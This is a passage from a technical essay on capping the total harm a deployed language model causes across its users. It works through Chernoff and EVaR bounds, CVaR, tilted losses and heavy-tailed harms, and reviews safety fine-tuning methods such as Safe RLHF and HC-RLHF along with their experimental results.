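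The difference grows when harms vary in size. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 expected units of harm come from incidents of size 1, and the other 100 come from ten expected incidents of size 10. The best s is then about 0.046, and subtracting 1 from each weight gives about 0.047 for a small incident and 0.58 for a large one. Training on the bound therefore penalizes a large incident about 12 times as much as a small one, instead of 10 times.

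The surrogate has a practical fault at the start of training. If expected harm is above the limit, the best s is zero, the bound is 1 and the gradient vanishes. The developer can avoid this by rearranging the constraint so that it is in units of harm:

(1/s) (Σ log E[exp(sX_i)] + log(1/α)) ≤ L

The smallest value of the left-hand side over all positive s is the entropic value at risk (EVaR) of total harm. It has a useful gradient no matter how far the model is over the limit.

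It also removes the incentive to gamble that came with maximising the probability of compliance. The part that depends on the model, (1/s) log E[exp(sS)], is the entropic risk. For a normally distributed loss, *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) gives it as the mean plus s/2 times the variance. More variance therefore always adds to the entropic risk, even when the model's expected harm is above the limit.

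### Minibatches and the logarithm

The sum over users is easy to estimate from a minibatch, because N times the average over a random sample of users is an unbiased estimate. The logarithm in each term is harder to estimate. The developer can't observe E[exp(sX)] for a user and has to average exp(sX) over a few simulated conversations, and the logarithm of that average underestimates log E[exp(sX)] on average.

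With only one conversation per user, log exp(sX) equals sX, so the surrogate becomes s(S − L) and does not account for chance. In the running example, its average value is about −9.5 instead of −4.84, which would give an upper bound of 0.007% on the exceedance probability. The true probability is more than ten times that, so the bound would be false.

The gradient estimate has a similar bias. *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) writes the gradient of the entropic risk as one expected value divided by another, and a ratio of two sample averages is generally a biased estimate of such a ratio. Larger samples reduce the bias but require more computation at each step.

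For rare harms there is a simple solution. The logarithm of any positive number u is at most u − 1, so the developer can replace the surrogate with:

Σ E[exp(sX_i) − 1] − sL

This is still a valid upper bound, and because it contains no logarithm, a minibatch gives unbiased estimates of the bound and its gradient. The bound is only slightly looser than the original here, because E[exp(sX)] differs from 1 by only about one part in a million.

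*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for cases where the logarithm has to stay. It adds one variable to the training problem and replaces the exponential with a function that eventually grows linearly. The resulting gradients are unbiased, and no sample's weight can exceed a set maximum. However, the approximation is never above the original, so a developer who wanted a guaranteed bound would have to add back the gap between them. With one such term per user, these gaps would add up.

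*LongTails* (2026) studies averages of logarithms that each contain a separate expected exponential, the same form as the Chernoff sum. It bounds the number of samples needed when each loss is convex, meaning roughly that its graph curves upward like a bowl. The bound includes a term proportional to the number of logarithms, so estimating a separate one for each of 100 million users would take a very large number of samples.

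An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a minibatch of 1,000 ordinary conversations would contain a harmful one only about 1% of the time. The developer would therefore have to sample risky requests more often and reweight the samples to correct for this.

### A tilt across examples is a different objective

Machine learning researchers already use a loss that looks much like the Chernoff bound. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss over N training examples with:

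(1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(t f_i))

Here f_i is the loss on example i and t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average loss. As t increases, the examples with the highest losses get more weight, and in the limit only the highest loss counts. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, raising t provably never increases the worst loss and never lowers the average loss.

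The tilted loss averages across examples before taking the logarithm, so it penalises inequality between them. The Chernoff bound instead averages over what might happen to one user, which penalises uncertainty. Suppose one model is certain to cause every user 1 unit of harm, and another is certain to cause half of the users 2 units each and the rest none. The total harm is the same for both models and perfectly predictable, so B(θ, s) is the same too. With t = 1, the tilted loss is 1 for the first model and about 1.43 for the second.

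The formulas are the same if the developer treats each user as a random draw from a population. The bound then becomes N log E[exp(sX)] − sL, where the expectation is over both who the user is and what happens to them. This bound also holds for a fixed set of independent users, but it is looser if their risks differ.

Even then, the harm limit and α determine the tilt, which is about 0.1 in the running example. Li and colleagues instead tried tilts from 0.1 to 200 and kept whichever worked best on held-out data. A large tilt can protect the worst-off users well, but it may increase total harm.

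### CVaR and the convex approximation

The exponential is one of many functions that could play this role. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider any function ψ (psi) that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, with ψ(0) equal to 1 and higher values above zero. Such a function is never below the jump from 0 to 1, so for any positive t:

P(S > L) ≤ E[ψ((S − L)/t)]

If ψ is the exponential and t is 1/s, this is the Chernoff bound again. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the resulting constraint the Bernstein approximation. The tightest choice of ψ is zero up to −1 and rises linearly after that. With this choice, the constraint requires the CVaR of total harm to be at most L.

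EVaR is never below CVaR (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*), so a cap on EVaR is stricter. In the running example, with α at 0.1%, it permits about 981 expected harms, compared with 994 for CVaR. But EVaR's exponential is easier to train on, because CVaR depends on how far the total exceeds some level, which can't be split into a separate term for each user. Nemirovski notes that estimating CVaR by simulation also becomes impractical when α is very small.

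Nemirovski and Shapiro's method requires the random quantities to be independent, with expected exponentials that are finite and easy to compute. The constraint must also be linear in the random quantities and convex in the decision. The approximate problem is then convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms can find it efficiently. János Pintér proposed a similar approximation earlier, but he fixed t in advance. Nemirovski and Shapiro showed how to optimise t together with the decision without losing convexity.

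The method was tested on a toy investment problem with 65 assets, one of which was cash. The aim was to find the portfolio with the highest profit that it had at least a 95% chance of reaching. The expected exponential of the returns was infinite, a difficulty that also arises when a few users suffer very large harm, so the returns were rounded down to a finite set of values.

The Bernstein approximation found a portfolio with a guaranteed profit of 0.0586 per dollar, where the guarantee was allowed to fail 5% of the time. In 10,000 simulations it failed only 0.2% of the time, which left room to tune the method by entering a larger permitted risk and checking the actual risk by simulation. Entering 30% raised the profit to 0.0689 with an actual risk of 4.3%. The best possible profit was, with high confidence, no more than 0.0799, so tuning closed about half the gap between the original profit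 and this upper bound.

The main alternative was to draw random scenarios and require the portfolio to meet its target in all of them. With 14,684 scenarios, this gave a profit of 0.0557, or 0.0674 after tuning. For a permitted risk of 0.1% and slightly greater confidence in the result, the theory required about 1.26 million scenarios, while the Bernstein approximation needed no more computation than before.

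An AI developer could tune the Chernoff bound too. In the running example, setting the nominal α to about 1% would permit roughly 1,002 expected harms, with an actual exceedance probability of about 0.1%. But the developer would then rely on the simulation instead of the bound, and simulations of rare events need many runs. Nemirovski and Shapiro estimate that confirming a risk of around 0.1% with 99.99% confidence takes more than 100,000 runs. More runs also won't correct a simulation that wrongly treats users as independent.

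### Which guarantees hold for a neural network?

A neural network's harm is not a convex function of its parameters, so gradient descent may settle on a model that is less useful than it could be, or fail to find one that meets the constraint even though one exists. For smooth non-convex losses, Li and colleagues prove only that the gradient of the tilted loss shrinks towards zero during training, and that it shrinks more slowly when the tilt is larger. In their experiments, which included neural networks, training took at most two to three times as long as with an ordinary loss.

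The bound holds even without convexity, because Markov's inequality applies to any fixed parameters. If B(θ, s) is at most log α for the finished model and some positive s, the model satisfies the chance constraint even if training stopped early or ended in a poor local minimum.

This is true only if the developer calculates B from correct inputs. Training lowers the estimated harm on the conversations it uses, partly by fitting their peculiarities, so the final estimate has to come from new conversations. The developer should also fix s before looking at the new conversations, because choosing the s that gives the lowest estimate makes the bound look lower than it is. Users' harms also have to be independent, or the expected exponential of the total will not be the product of the users' expected exponentials. Nemirovski calls independence the "actual bottleneck" in applying the approximation.

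The bound is also as sensitive to errors in the harm rate as the normal formula is. If the true rate in the running example is 5% higher than the developer's estimate, the correct Chernoff bound is about 31% instead of 0.79%.

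## Which language-model training methods come closest?

Several methods train a language model to be useful while controlling some measure of harm. Some bound average harm, some bound the share of harmful examples, and others focus on the worst answers. Those that use a probability may define it over answers, examples or sets of training data. None limits the total harm of a deployment, but together they include most of what such a method would need.

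### Safe RLHF: a bound on average cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. The harmfulness comparisons train a second scoring model, the cost model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, state the problem as maximising expected reward subject to:

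E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0

Here c is the cost, x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. During training, a multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward, rising while the average cost is above the threshold and falling while it is below.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost per answer across prompts, regardless of the number of users. For many small, independent harms, a limit on the average would be almost enough. But the cost model's scores don't measure amounts of harm, and harmless answers can have negative scores. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones in the average. For example, 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 99 average out to zero, even though the 99 good answers do nothing to reduce the harm from the bad one.

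*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Safe RLHF's cost model for learning from comparisons. A comparison shows only which of two answers is less safe, so training can push a harmless answer's score into the harmful range because the other answer was even safer. In one example, the user wanted sensitive information from government databases, and the reply refused and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Safe RLHF's cost model rated this refusal unsafe. The paper's own cost model, which learns from answers labeled safe or unsafe, rated it safe.

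Pandit and colleagues also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on any expected cost above the threshold. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight of at least R/ε ensures that the best model's expected cost is no more than ε over the threshold. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. However, the guarantee still applies only to the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

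### A chance constraint on safety examples

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) presents the method closest in form to a harm limit. The method addresses harmful fine-tuning. When a developer trains a finished model further for a particular task, the model can become more likely to answer dangerous requests, even if the new training data is harmless.

Their method uses a set of n safety examples, each a prompt x_i with a safe answer y_i. The worsening on example i is the drop in the log-probability of the safe answer since fine-tuning began:

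Δ_i(θ) = log p_0(y_i | x_i) − log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here p_0 is the reference model, from which fine-tuning starts. The chance constraint is that no more than a fraction α of the examples may worsen by more than a threshold τ (tau):

(1/n) Σ 1{Δ_i(θ) > τ} ≤ α

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A cap on average worsening would not have the same effect. With a cap of 0.01, for example, nearly 10% of the examples could worsen by more than 0.1 while the rest stayed the same.

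The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a function that is never below it. An exponential would turn the constraint into a cap on the entropic risk of Δ, but their experiments use a ramp:

φ(Δ) = max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0)

The number β (beta) sets the slope of the ramp. The ramp is the same function that led to CVaR in Nemirovski and Shapiro's method, except that here the slope is fixed in advance. If the ramp's average over all examples is at most α, the original constraint holds too.

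The main experiments set τ to 0.1, β to 10 and α to 5%. With these values the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the constraint becomes:

(1/n) Σ max(Δ_i(θ), 0) ≤ 0.005

In practice, the method therefore caps an average, but improvements on some examples cannot offset worsening on others. The 5% guarantee follows from Markov's inequality, because if more than 5% of the examples worsened by over 0.1, this average would exceed 0.005. With these settings, the ramp has the same slope for every example that has worsened, whether by 0.01 or by 1, although Entesari and Fazlyab describe the method as emphasising examples near or above the threshold.

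### Correcting the gradient

Write g for the average of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint holds when g is zero or negative. At each training step, Entesari and Fazlyab start with the ordinary direction, −∇ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on the new task. They keep this direction if it would not raise g too fast. Otherwise they use the closest direction d that satisfies:

∇g · d ≤ −κg

The constant κ (kappa) controls how fast the model may use up its remaining slack. This problem has an exact solution:

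d = −∇ℓ − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (−∇g · ∇ℓ + κg) / ‖∇g‖²)

Suppose g is −0.05 and κ is 1, so g may rise at a rate of at most 0.05. If the ordinary direction would raise g at a rate of 0.25 and ‖∇g‖² is 4, then λ is (0.25 − 0.05)/4, or 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 times ∇g slows the rise to the allowed rate of 0.05. The developer does not have to choose a penalty weight, but each training step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

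The model is guaranteed to stay within the constraint throughout training only if the values of g and its gradient are exact. In the experiments, both are estimated from minibatches of ten safety examples, and Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to allow for the estimation error.

### What the experiments found

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models with publicly available parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of answers with safety labels, and used the same examples for the constraint. They then fine-tuned the models to classify the sentiment of short texts, sort news stories by topic or solve school mathematics problems. Half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Finally, they used an automatic classifier to judge each model's answers to 700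 new harmful prompts.

For every model and task, the share of harmful answers with the chance constraint stayed within about one percentage point of its level before fine-tuning. The table gives the results for mathematics, including three of the seven rival methods. Each cell shows the share of harmful answers, then task accuracy.

| Training | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
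| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
| AsFT | 34.8% / 13.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 79.6% / 20.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

Entesari and Fazlyab write in their abstract that their method consistently outperforms its rivals, but it had the lowest share of harmful answers in only four of the nine combinations of model and task. On Qwen 3.5 9B, SafeLoRA, which adjusts the model after fine-tuning, did better on all three tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be compared by how much accuracy they gain while keeping harm at its previous level. By that standard, their method beats SafeLoRA and AsFT in mathematics,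 although its accuracy varied considerably across the three training runs.

The constraint also depends heavily on the reference model. The initial safety training raised the share of harmful answers for two of the three models, from 43% to 55% on Qwen 3.5 9B and from 55% to 79% on Llama. The chance constraint then preserved these higher levels. A harm limit would have to apply to the harm itself rather than to the change from an earlier model.

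Further tests show that the log-probability of a safe answer is an imperfect measure of harm. After another method, Antibody, had lowered the share of harmful answers from Qwen 3.5 4B to 20%, fine-tuning with the chance constraint still raised it to between 35% and 38%. Changing α also didn't control harm precisely. In single runs on the sentiment task, the share of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 32% as α rose from 1% to 20%, with no clear trend.

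### From a share of examples to a total

If harm is a yes-or-no event and the safety examples are a random sample of users, capping the share of users harmed at L/N also caps the expected number harmed at L, where N is the number of users and L is the limit on total harm. With 100 million users and a limit of 1,100, the cap is 1.1 in 100,000. Entesari and Fazlyab's 5% cap is about 4,500 times higher and would allow an expected 5 million harms.

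The two figures are not directly comparable, because safety prompts are far more dangerous than ordinary requests. But even if only 1 user in 1,000 sent such a prompt in a month, and 5% of those users came to harm, there would be 5,000 harms. If a developer applied the much smaller share to the set of 5,000 examples, it would allow 0.055 of an example, which means none. The set would need about 91,000 examples to allow even one.

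The constraint also sets no safety margin, because its probability refers to an example picked at random from the dataset. A developer could add a margin by lowering the cap to about 1,002 expected harms, the most the normal formula allows when α is 0.1%.

### HC-RLHF: confidence about the average

Chittepu and colleagues keep Safe RLHF's constraint on expected cost but address the developer's uncertainty about whether the finished model satisfies it. Their method, high-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), divides the available prompts into a training set and a test set. During training it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

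average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the cost threshold, and K depends on the required confidence and the number of samples. The finished model then answers the test prompts, and Student's t-test gives an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. If this bound is above τ, HC-RLHF returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model with too high an expected cost is at most δ (delta). This probability is over the random draw of data, so if many developers drew their own prompts and ran HC-RLHF, no more than a fraction δ of them should end up with a model that breaks the constraint. The margin resembles the one for total harm, but it shrinks as the developer collects more prompts, not as more people use the model. HC-RLHF therefore addresses uncertainty about the harm rate but not month-to-month variation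 in total harm.

HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2 1.5B, and the allowed failure probability δ set to 10%. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. However, every model passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test can catch an unsafe one. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

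A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B at five harm thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each method had only one run per threshold. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts, it judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts after release matches the test data.

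### Concentrating on the worst answers

Other methods replace average cost with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost.

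Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), trains on a weaker condition. It adds up the new model's cost reductions at the quantiles where costs fall and requires the sum to reach a set amount. It does not subtract the increases at other quantiles, so it guarantees the full reduction in risk only if costs rise at no quantile. The developer can weight the quantiles equally to target average cost, or put all the weight on the highest ones to target CVaR.

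In tests on Qwen2.5 3B, the cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. For RAD, the share was 97% with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with weights concentrated on a single quantile. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons, more harmful in 25%, and equally harmful in the rest.

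The CVaR version also had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, even though fewer of its answers were harmful. Its highest scores were lower, so the higher average must come from lower-scoring answers, most of which were safe under both methods. Lowering the score of an already harmless answer reduces the average but doesn't prevent any harm. For yes-or-no harms, a developer would therefore learn more from the share of harmful answers than from the average score.

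Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the answers a model might give to each prompt. An earlier method, RA-RLHF, trains a model to do well on the worst fraction of its answers, but it requires a new model for each fraction. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so a medical service could choose a more cautious setting than a creative-writing tool.

The paper's main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and measured safety as the negative of a cost score, so higher is safer. On the worst 20% of answers to prompts from a safety dataset, the paper's model averaged 8.54. RA-RLHF averaged 8.58 when trained for the worst 20%, but only 5.57 when trained for the worst 90%, which is close to training for the average over all answers.

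Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, go further by applying a risk measure, either CVaR or entropic risk, each time the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word). They tested Llama 3 8B on 569 recorded interactions, some of them harmful. The CVaR version detected 81% of the harmful interactions and cleared 49% of the harmless ones. SACPO, a method that constrains average cost, detected 83% but cleared only 23%. The test measured how well the model recognises danger, not how often it causes harm.

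All these methods deal with individual bad answers, whereas a harm limit is meant to prevent months in which the total harm is high. For rare yes-or-no harms, this difference removes most of the benefit of CVaR. If 1 answer in 100,000 causes harm, the worst fifth of answers contains all the harmful ones, so the harm rate within that fifth is 5 in 100,000. This CVaR is always five times the average, so reducing it is the same as reducing the average. CVaR over answers makes a difference when some answers do much more harm than others, but it still does not reflect how harms to separate users add up.

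### Probabilistic constraints in robotics

Robotics researchers have worked on constraints that concern a whole run instead of a single action. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to remain in a safe region throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. They derived a formula for the gradient of this probability:

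∇P(safe) = E[G Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the robot takes action a_t in situation s_t. G is 1 if the robot stays safe for the whole run and 0 otherwise, so training makes every action in a safe run more likely.

The same formula works for a harm limit if a run is one month of use, each action is an answer, and G is 1 when total harm stays within L. It gives the exact gradient of the probability of staying within the limit. But as with other direct estimates, too few simulated months would exceed the limit to provide much training signal.

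Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their theory covers probabilistic constraints, and like Entesari and Fazlyab, they make the smallest change to each training step that satisfies a condition on the constraint. But constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they limited the expected number of unsafe moments instead. If a run has at most 0.05 unsafe moments on average, the probability of having any is at most 5%.

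With this substitute, a simulated humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl with fewer safety violations than under ordinary training. The policies also worked on a real humanoid, and a real drone avoided moving obstacles. On the squatting task, ordinary training with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well if the researchers chose the right penalty weight.

The substitute suits constraints that allow no violations, but it would be far too strict for a harm limit of 1,100. By this reasoning, the developer could permit only about 1.1 expected harms to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below 0.1%. The Chernoff bound allows about 981 because it assumes the harms are independent, which makes a monthly total far above the expected number unlikely.

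### Assembling a method for total harm

The table compares what these methods bound with what a harm limit requires.

| Method | What it bounds or improves | What the average or probability ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Expected cost of an answer | Prompts and answers |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of safety examples that worsen too much | Examples in a fixed dataset |
| HC-RLHF | Expected cost of an answer | Training and test data |
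| RAD | Quantiles of cost, compared with a reference model | Prompts and answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Average reward of the worst answers | Possible answers to each prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | Risk at each step of an answer | Possible next tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Probability of staying safe throughout a run | Whole runs |
| Harm limit | Probability that total harm stays within L | Whole periods of use by all users |

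A developer could combine parts of these methods to train a model to limit total harm. None of the papers tests the following procedure, which assumes that users' harms are independent and each lie between 0 and 1.

1. **Build a harm model.** It should estimate the harm from a user's conversations on a scale that starts at zero, so that good answers cannot cancel bad ones. Safe RLHF's cost model would need recalibration against known cases of harm.
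2. **Sample user histories.** Each history covers one person's requests over the whole month, because several small harms to the same person are not independent. The current model has to write new answers, and since these affect what people ask next, a second model may have to play the user. The developer samples risky histories more often and reweights them to match the real population.
3. **Calculate the surrogate.** With the version of the Chernoff bound that has no logarithm in each user's term, the constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0, where g(θ) = (N × E[exp(sX) − 1] + log(1/α))/s − L. For a limit of 1,100 and α at 0.1%, a suitable s is about 0.115. A model with 1,000 expected harms would then have a g of about 20, so training would have to make it safer.
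4. **Correct each training step.** The developer estimates the gradient of g by weighting each history by exp(sX) − 1. Entesari and Fazlyab's formula then combines this with the gradient for usefulness.
5. **Test the finished model on new histories.** As in HC-RLHF, the developer releases it only if an upper confidence bound on g is at or below zero. If the confidence bound fails with probability at most δ, the probability of releasing a model that then exceeds the limit is at most α + δ.

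The estimates in the third step would be very noisy. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is at high risk and that these users suffer 900 of the 1,000 expected harms. A minibatch of 1,000 high-risk histories would contain about nine harms, give or take three, so the estimated total could easily be off by 300, while the safety margin is only about 119. To reduce the error to 1%, the developer would need about 10,000 observed harms, or roughly 1.1 million high-risk histories. Averaging over many training steps would help, but the model changes during those steps. The other 100 harms, which nearly equal the whole margin, would be even harder to measure because they are spread over almost 100 million ordinary users.

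HC-RLHF's final test is a t-test, which assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. That assumption can be badly wrong when almost every history has zero harm. For yes-or-no harms, an exact confidence bound on a proportion would be safer.

A useful experiment would compare this procedure with a simpler one, Safe RLHF with the same harm model and a cap of 981 expected harms. The two should produce nearly the same model if all harms are the same size, so the added complexity is likely to be worthwhile only if harms vary in size.

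## What if a few users suffer very large harm?

The procedure at the end of the previous section assumes that no user suffers more than one unit of harm. In practice, faulty code might waste an hour of one user's time but cost another user, a company, millions of dollars. If extreme cases are common enough, a single one can push total harm over the limit. The Chernoff bound can then become infinite, and the developer needs other ways to control the exceedance probability.

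### Power-law tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare so slowly that one of them can dominate a sum. The usual model is a power law, and its simplest form is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum harm of 1, it is:

P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1

The number a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, the average harm is 3, and the probability of a harm is 1 in 1,000 above 100 and 1 in 1 million above 10,000. Under an exponential distribution with the same average, the probability of a harm above 100 would be about 3 in a quadrillion.

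It is unclear whether harms from AI models follow a power law, but some related losses seem to. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of the tail index, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 1 or less for some cost overruns in information technology projects. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines insurance for AI agents, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control extreme risks.

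### Why the exponential bound fails

The Chernoff bound depends on E[exp(sX)], which is infinite for every positive s when X follows a power law, because the exponential grows faster than any power shrinks. For example, if s is 0.001, exp(sX) is exp(10), or about 22,000, for a harm of 10,000, and exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, for a harm of 100,000. But with an index of 1.5, the probability of exceeding these levels falls only from 1 in 1 million to about 1 in 32 million.

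A developer could easily miss this problem, because the average of exp(sX) over any finite sample is finite. Training would then use an estimate that rises sharply whenever a new extreme case appears.

The bound also fails for some tails that are thinner than any power law. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) studies tails that fall roughly like exp(−x^r), with r below 1. For these tails too, E[exp(sX)] is infinite, and an extreme total usually comes from a single very large term.

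### One extreme case

If harms follow a power law and the total is far above its expected value Nμ, one user's harm usually accounts for almost all of the excess. For a large margin t:

P(S − Nμ > t) ≈ N × P(X > t)

The right-hand side is roughly the probability that at least one user suffers harm greater than t. It includes the factor N because any of the N users could be that user. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) explains that the rule holds because many smaller harms are very unlikely to add up to such an excess, and because the other users' total varies too little to change how large the one extreme harm has to be.

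Suppose 1 million users suffer independent Pareto harms with an index of 1.5, so the expected total is 3 million. For the chance that the total exceeds this by at least 10%, or 300,000, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 300,000^(−1.5), which is about 0.6%. The chance of a 20% excess is about 0.2%. If the harms were exponentially distributed with the same mean, the total would have a standard deviation of only 3,000. A 10% excess would then be 100 standard deviations above the expected total, which in practice never happens.

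Data from most months would give no sign that a few users could suffer very large harm. In a typical month, the largest single harm is about 13,000, which is less than half a percent of the total.

Lowering the probability of exceeding the limit also requires a much wider margin. In this example, a probability of 1% requires a margin of about 215,000, and 0.1% requires 1 million. For 0.01%, the margin is 4.6 million, which is more than the expected total. Under the normal formula, going from 1% to 0.1% widens the margin by only a third. Adding users reduces the risk slowly. With 100 million users, the chance of a 10% excess is still about 0.06%.

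The formula assumes that users' harms are independent and follow the same power law. If the index is below 2, it is accurate whenever N × P(X > t) is small. If the index is above 2, ordinary variation matters too. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, describe a result by Nagaev that adds the two effects:

P(S − Nμ > t) ≈ 1 − Φ(t/(σ√N)) + N × P(X > t)

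With an index of 3 and 1 million users, the expected total is 1.5 million and the standard deviation is 866. An excess of about 3,500 over the expected total, or four standard deviations, is as likely to come from one user's very large harm as from ordinary variation across many users. For an excess of 5,000, the normal formula gives a probability of 4 in a billion, but the actual probability is roughly 1 in 100,000. A developer who sets α at 0.1% could still rely on the normal formula, because the margin is only about three standard deviations.

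### Infinite variance and infinite mean

If the index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the developer can't set a margin in standard deviations. For an index a between 1 and 2, typical deviations from the expected total grow in proportion to N^(1/a), where N is the number of users, instead of the square root of N as they would with finite variance. With an index of 1.5, having 100 times as many users makes typical deviations about 22 times as large, compared with 10 times under square-root growth.

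If the index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite as well. Minimising expected harm then can't distinguish between models, because they all have an infinite expected total. CVaR is also infinite, but Chen and Wang point out that value at risk stays finite. A chance constraint therefore still makes sense in this case, unlike minimising expected harm or CVaR.

The law of large numbers no longer keeps harm per user stable either. With a tail index of 0.65, which is in the range estimated for cyber losses, doubling the number of users multiplies the typical total harm by about 2.9. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, show that the average of several independent Pareto losses with infinite mean is more likely than a single such loss to exceed any given level. The value at risk of the total is therefore higher than the sum of the separate values at risk for every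 α. A developer could always make its products look safer by having them assessed separately, and switching to CVaR would not help.

### What CVaR gives up

For an index above 1, CVaR is finite and can replace the exponential bound. *Optimization under rare events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) studies the use of CVaR in linear programs. A planner chooses quantities x, such as the amounts of several activities. Profit and random losses both grow in proportion to x, and the probability that the losses exceed a threshold must be at most δ. The paper calculates how much profit the planner gives up by capping CVaR instead of this probability, as δ approaches zero.

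With light tails, the ratio of the two profits approaches 1. When a loss exceeds the threshold, the overshoot is small relative to the threshold, so CVaR and value at risk are almost equal. Blanchet and colleagues count some stretched-exponential tails as light, so CVaR can work well even where the Chernoff bound is infinite.

With power-law tails of index a, the ratio approaches 1 − 1/a. We can see why from a single Pareto loss, whose CVaR is a/(a − 1) times its value at risk, however small δ is. To bring CVaR down to the threshold, the planner has to multiply x by 1 − 1/a. This leaves two thirds of the best profit when the index is 3, and only one third when it is 1.5.

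Total harm approaches this limit gradually, because much of it is predictable. Suppose the developer in the 3 million example can scale every user's harm by the same factor, perhaps by restricting how much each person uses the model, and usefulness changes in proportion. The single-case formula gives these results:

| Permitted probability | Margin for the chance constraint | Margin for CVaR | Usefulness under CVaR, as a share of the best possible |
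|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 215,000 | 646,000 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 million | 3.0 million | 67% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 million | 13.9 million | 45% |
| 0.001% | 21.5 million | 64.6 million | 36% |

CVaR is therefore a reasonable choice at 1%, but it causes a large loss at 0.01%. *The scaling behaviors in achieving high reliability via chance-constrained optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) independently found the same kind of constant-factor loss for a wider class of problems, including some with nonlinear constraints. In that setting, the CVaR solution is nearly proportional to the best one, so the planner can recover most of the loss by rescaling the solution until it only just satisfies the chance constraint. This simple adjustment isn't available for a neural network, because multiplying all its parameters by a constant would not scale its harm in proportion.

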